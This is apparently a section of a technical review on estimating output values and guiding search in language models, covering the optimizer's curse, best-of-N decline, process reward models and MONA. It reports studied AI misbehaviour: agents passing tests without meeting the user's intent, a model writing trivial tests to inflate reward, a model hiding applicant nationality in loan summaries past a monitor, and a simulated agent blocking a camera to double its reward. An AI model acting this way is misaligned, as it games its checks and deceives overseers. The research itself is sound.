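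Across 12 combinations of models and mathematics benchmarks, CES reached 57.4 percent accuracy with at most half the usual tokens. Conformal Thinking reached 41.5 percent with the same signal and 50 held-out problems. When neither method could give up, the gap narrowed considerably, with CES at 56.7 percent and Conformal Thinking at 53.8 percent. Thresholds that Conformal Thinking set for one model and benchmark also did much worse on others, while CES needed no adjustment.

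But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Ville's inequality here limits only false alarms about the signal, not wrong answers. A model produces the same evidence whether it settles firmly on a wrong answer or the right one. Even an exact value, which has no drift, would make the first gambler richer while it stayed above its slow-moving average.

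## When selection or a flawed judge undermines the forecast

Testers usually apply an estimator to text that the base model wrote without guidance. In use, a program may pick the candidate with the highest estimate, which favors candidates that the estimator overrates. Guidance also continues after each forecast, which changes how the output will end. And if the judge makes mistakes, even perfect forecasts of its verdicts lead the program toward outputs that the judge overrates.

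### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a program compares 16 next steps that each have a true value of 0.5. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 16 such errors averages about 1.77 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about 0.68.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations. It is still 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart. (The original paper had 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.)

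Outcome calibration doesn't prevent overestimates of the selected candidate. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with an 80 percent approval rate for every candidate, and half are hard, with a 40 percent rate. An estimator gives 0.7 to a random three-quarters of the candidates for easy prompts and a random quarter of those for hard prompts. It gives the rest 0.5. Both estimates match the approval rates of the candidates that receive them. But among 16 candidates for a hard prompt, at least one will get 0.7 about 99 percent of the time. The highest-rated candidate therefore almost always has an estimate of 0.7, while its chance of approval averages 0.6 across easy and hard prompts. A system could detect the error by also looking at the other 15 estimates, since about 12 of the 16 candidates get 0.7 on an easy prompt and only about 4 on a hard one.

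Picking the top candidate can still be the right decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, points out that someone who only wants the best option needs to know which one it is, but not its value. The inflated estimate does harm when a program compares it with a fixed threshold. If the program accepts any estimate above 0.65, a single candidate from the first example would pass 7 percent of the time, but the best of 16 would pass 67 percent.

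Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate by Bayes's rule, which pulls it toward the average. If true values and errors are both normally distributed,

adjusted estimate = m + (v̂ − m) · s² / (s² + σ²),

where m is the average true value, s is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is that of the errors. In the first example s is 0, so every estimate returns to 0.5. When all errors have the same σ, the ranking stays the same. When they don't, it can change. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.1, an estimate of 0.70 with σ = 0.2 falls to 0.54, while an estimate of 0.65 with σ = 0.05 falls only to 0.62.

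Rollouts suffer from the same curse if a program uses them both to choose a candidate and to report its value. With eight rollouts for each of the 16 equal candidates, the candidate with the highest success rate would show a rate of about 0.80 on average, but fresh rollouts from it would average 0.5.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much reusing test questions inflates scores. Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept the best of four rewrites if it scored higher than the current version. With the same 16 questions in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates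 were still off by about 6 points.

### When more candidates lead to worse outputs

The curse makes the winner disappointing, but it doesn't by itself make a larger search worse than a smaller one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when best-of-N sampling declines as N grows. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates that outscore a fraction u of all possible candidates for the prompt. The average quality of the winner is then

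∫₀¹ Q(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

At N = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of scores. Quality can decline with N only if Q falls over some range of scores, so that higher-scoring candidates there are worse. A fall confined to the top 1 percent would barely affect a measure of ranking accuracy that covers all candidates.

Whether Q falls as N grows depends on the type of error. If errors are normal and independent of quality, Q never falls. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores mostly reflect those errors, and the winner is eventually no better than a random candidate. If errors are larger for bad outputs, the winner can be worse than a random candidate. In one simulation of this last case, best-of-N performance declined even though the scorer's ranking accuracy was 83 percent.

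Such declines were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on answers from four language models to five kinds of task, and found clear failures only in code generation. In a separate experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers per mathematics problem. None showed a statistically clear decline when given the question along with the answer. When they were given only the answer, accuracy with one of them peaked at N = 4 on MATH-500 and fell 6 points by N = 256.

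Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, reach a gloomier conclusion about normal errors. In their model, one correct candidate competes with n − 1 wrong ones. The best wrong score gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from selection, and they expect search to stop helping once this bonus exceeds the quality gap Δ. That happens when n passes

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

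which is about 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise and 91 if it is three times the noise. The two results are compatible, because Dalal and colleagues assume that a larger pool contains only more wrong candidates. Independent sampling would also add correct ones.

In the experiments, beam search kept up to four partial solutions and considered up to 16 candidates per step. When a process reward model scored the candidates, keeping four partial solutions instead of one raised the accuracy of three language models by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. When the score was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it, accuracy was flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. The accuracy after the largest drop had a standard error of 3.4 points, so that drop may be partly due to chance. A real drop would suggest that perplexity is systematically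 wrong, since predictable text can be incorrect.

Searches over partial outputs also risk discarding a good prefix, which they can't recover later. If each step had a 1 percent chance of eliminating every prefix that could still lead to a correct answer, 39 percent of searches would fail within 50 steps. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) tries to reduce this risk by keeping a varied set of prefixes. Its method maximizes the sum of their scores minus a penalty for similarity, which is twice as large for four identical prefixes as for four unrelated ones. Similar prefixes tend to share errors, so without the penalty, variations on one overrated idea could fill the whole set.

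On MATH-500, this beat ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points across two language models and two budgets. The reported average improvement of 17 to 35 percent is relative, and much of it comes from two AIME sets with only 30 problems each. Ordinary beam search also gained 3 to 4 points on MATH-500 when its budget rose from 16 to 64 partial solutions, so over-optimization had not yet outweighed the benefit of more search.

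*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) provides stronger evidence against step-by-step search. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Qwen step scorer on 23 sets of math problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 answers, by final score | 72.7% |
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 partial solutions | 71.8% |
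| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| At least one of 8 answers correct | 79.8% |

The tree searches generated many more tokens than best-of-8 but did no better. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help either, although the last row shows that the language model often produced correct answers that the scorer failed to pick.

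Cinquin and colleagues also report that the correlation between scores and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This is weaker evidence, because exact values would also correlate less with the verdict earlier in a solution. In the two-token example, their correlation with the verdict is 0.41 after the first token and 1 at the end. Another weakness is that the scorer checks steps rather than forecasting the final verdict.

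### Why values rise under guidance

Exact values stop being a martingale when guidance chooses the tokens. The value-weighted sampling that Rohatgi and colleagues analyze multiplies each token's base-model probability by V(xa) / V(x), so the average value one token later is

Σ p(a | x) · V(xa)² / V(x) = V(x) + Var / V(x),

where Var is the variance of the next value under the base model. In the two-token example, the variance at the start is 0.04, so the average rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.04/0.6 = 0.667. It then rises to 1, because the guided model writes only approved outputs. A drift test on guided text would reject these estimates even though they are exact.

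The estimate of 0.8 after A is still correct if guidance stops there and the base model finishes the output. If guidance continues, approval is certain. Testers therefore need to decide whether the estimate should forecast approval with or without further guidance.

Evaluators can check forecasts about the base model by taking prefixes from guided outputs, turning guidance off and letting the base model finish them. They can test for drift by sampling the next tokens from the base model at the same prefixes. To check forecasts about guided outputs, they should leave guidance on and compare the estimates with the resulting judgments.

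Retesting matters because guidance favors prefixes whose value is overestimated. Sampling in proportion to the estimates does this less than picking the highest one. If every candidate is actually worth 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen candidate's estimate averages 0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.52 with sampling and 0.68 when the highest of 16 is picked.

Reweighting guided text by the base model's probabilities can sometimes replace new base-model samples, but it can't restore outputs that guidance never produces. In the two-token example, guided text contains no rejections, so reweighting it can't show that the base model fails 20 percent of the time after A. When the goal is to forecast guided outputs, van der Laan and Kallus suggest keeping an estimator trained on a large body of other data and recalibrating its scale on a smaller sample from the process it will forecast.

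Retraining the value estimates on guided completions changes what they forecast. In the two-token example, every guided output is approved, so the retrained estimates would be 1 after both A and B. They would forecast guided outputs perfectly, but using them to guide the original base model would give A and B equal probability again.

A designer could instead treat the guided model as the new base model and repeat the procedure. With penalized guidance, each round multiplies the model's probabilities by the same tilt again, so k rounds with a penalty weight of β have the same effect as one round with β/k. At β = 1, the approval rate in the two-token example would rise from 60 percent to 80, 92 and 97 percent over three rounds. Each round would also move the model farther from the original, even though the penalty weight stays the same.

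The designer can avoid both problems by collecting prefixes from guided outputs and having the original base model complete them. This trains the estimator on the kind of text it will score without changing what it forecasts.

### Perfect forecasts of mistaken judgments

Suppose the base model solves a difficult problem correctly 1 percent of the time, and another 1 percent of the time writes a wrong answer that the judge approves. Guidance with exact values would produce only approved answers. Half of them would be wrong, but the share of correct answers would rise from 1 to 50 percent. If the judge scored those wrong answers slightly higher than the correct ones, however, a search for the highest score would return only wrong answers.

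The estimates in this example are calibrated and free of drift, because every test compares them with the same mistaken judge. Finding the fault requires a better judge, such as an expert with more time or a set of hidden tests. Having that judge examine guided outputs is more efficient, because about one in two would contain the deception, compared with one in a hundred ordinary outputs.

Coding agents, for example, can write code that passes the available tests without doing what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026) tracks this kind of reward hacking as agents search for better programs. More search did not reliably remove it, and the most severe cases often got worse. Combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, according to research reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Averaging the models' scores would not remove a mistake they all share.

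### Human labels for individual steps

If final judgments are unreliable, a designer can score steps on grounds other than the expected final judgment. Uesato and colleagues proposed supervising mathematical reasoning step by step in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues developed the method further in 2023. Lightman's team had people check each step of a solution and trained a verifier to predict their labels. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such techniques, puts the gain over a verifier trained on final answers at about 8 percent.

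Step labels can penalize a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which a check of the answer alone would reward. But they require people to read every step and be able to tell whether it is correct. In the comparison of Qwen scorers described earlier, human labels were much better than rollout labels for finding the first mistake, but slightly worse for choosing among finished answers.

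Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that reinforcement learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, if the training data cover the relevant behavior well enough. They argue that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But polynomial factors can be large. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, a 100-step solution could require 10,000 times as much data. The theorem also doesn't help when the outcome judge is wrong. The choice between outcome and step rewards then depends on whether people can judge steps more reliably than results.

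### Progress under another model

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) proposes rewarding a step for how much it raises the chance of success when a different model finishes the solution. This can help when the base model almost never succeeds. For example, a useful step might leave the base model's chance of success near 1 percent but raise a somewhat stronger model's chance from 30 to 50 percent.

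A model that is too strong is less helpful. If it succeeded 99.0 percent of the time without a useful step and 99.1 percent of the time with it, measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 20,000 rollouts from each prefix. Even with a well-chosen model, the designer has to run rollouts from a second model, and the resulting values don't forecast how often the base model will succeed.

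These progress rewards average zero over the second model's own next steps, but not necessarily over the base model's. If the base model's steps are usually worse than the second model's, their average progress is negative. A drift test on base-model text would therefore flag the second model's values even if they were exact.

Jia and colleagues narrow the disagreement with outcome forecasting by proving that the advantage function of any model, which measures how much better a step is than that model's average step, can serve as an optimal process reward. For text with a single final judgment, the advantages of an output's steps add up, as TD errors do, to the final judgment minus that model's value for the prompt. That value is the same for every output to the prompt, so maximizing the sum also maximizes the final judgment. The choice of model can change how quickly training finds good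 steps, but it doesn't correct a mistaken judge.

### Approval that outcomes never correct

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing final outcomes from the reward for earlier steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it, which can teach a model to prepare a trick several steps in advance. MONA instead rewards each step with

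immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be. The overseer doesn't revise it after seeing the outcome. Since later approvals don't count toward an earlier step's reward, successive approvals don't need to form a martingale either.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in tasks designed so that a model could increase its reward by cheating. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which led to high rewards even though the code did poorly on better, hidden tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured rewards but better code.

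In another task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary in ways that a monitor missed. For example, one summary described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably, while another described those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more suspicion. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

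A variation on the loan task replaced the overseer's approval with a rollout. A frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and the quality of that decision became the reward for the summary. This reward is a sampled estimate of the summary's exact value. The cheating returned because the trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions responded to it. Since the reward measured the outcome correctly, it also rewarded the hidden message that improved the outcome.

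MONA's main drawback is that a model won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which looked like a blunder at first when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected test answers. They wrote in January 2025 that current systems probably didn't need MONA and that developers should try better monitoring first. Their language-model experiments had only two steps per episode, so they don't show how well the method would work on long tasks.

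Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that overseers rate an answer after viewing a simulation of its results, because a pleasing answer can turn out badly. Farquhar and colleagues respond that such hindsight can reward tricks spread over several steps, and that other methods should address flattery within a single answer. They also cite Ngo's 2020 warning that a model might learn to plan ahead on its own despite short-sighted training.

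An overseer's mistakes can also persist if outcomes never correct them. Farquhar and colleagues explored this in a simple simulation where an agent is rewarded for pushing a block into a hole, but can obstruct a camera to collect the reward twice. When the overseer's approval was accurate, an agent trained one step at a time did the task properly. As they added noise to the approval, the agent needed to take more future rewards into account to perform well, and doing so made it more likely to obstruct the camera.
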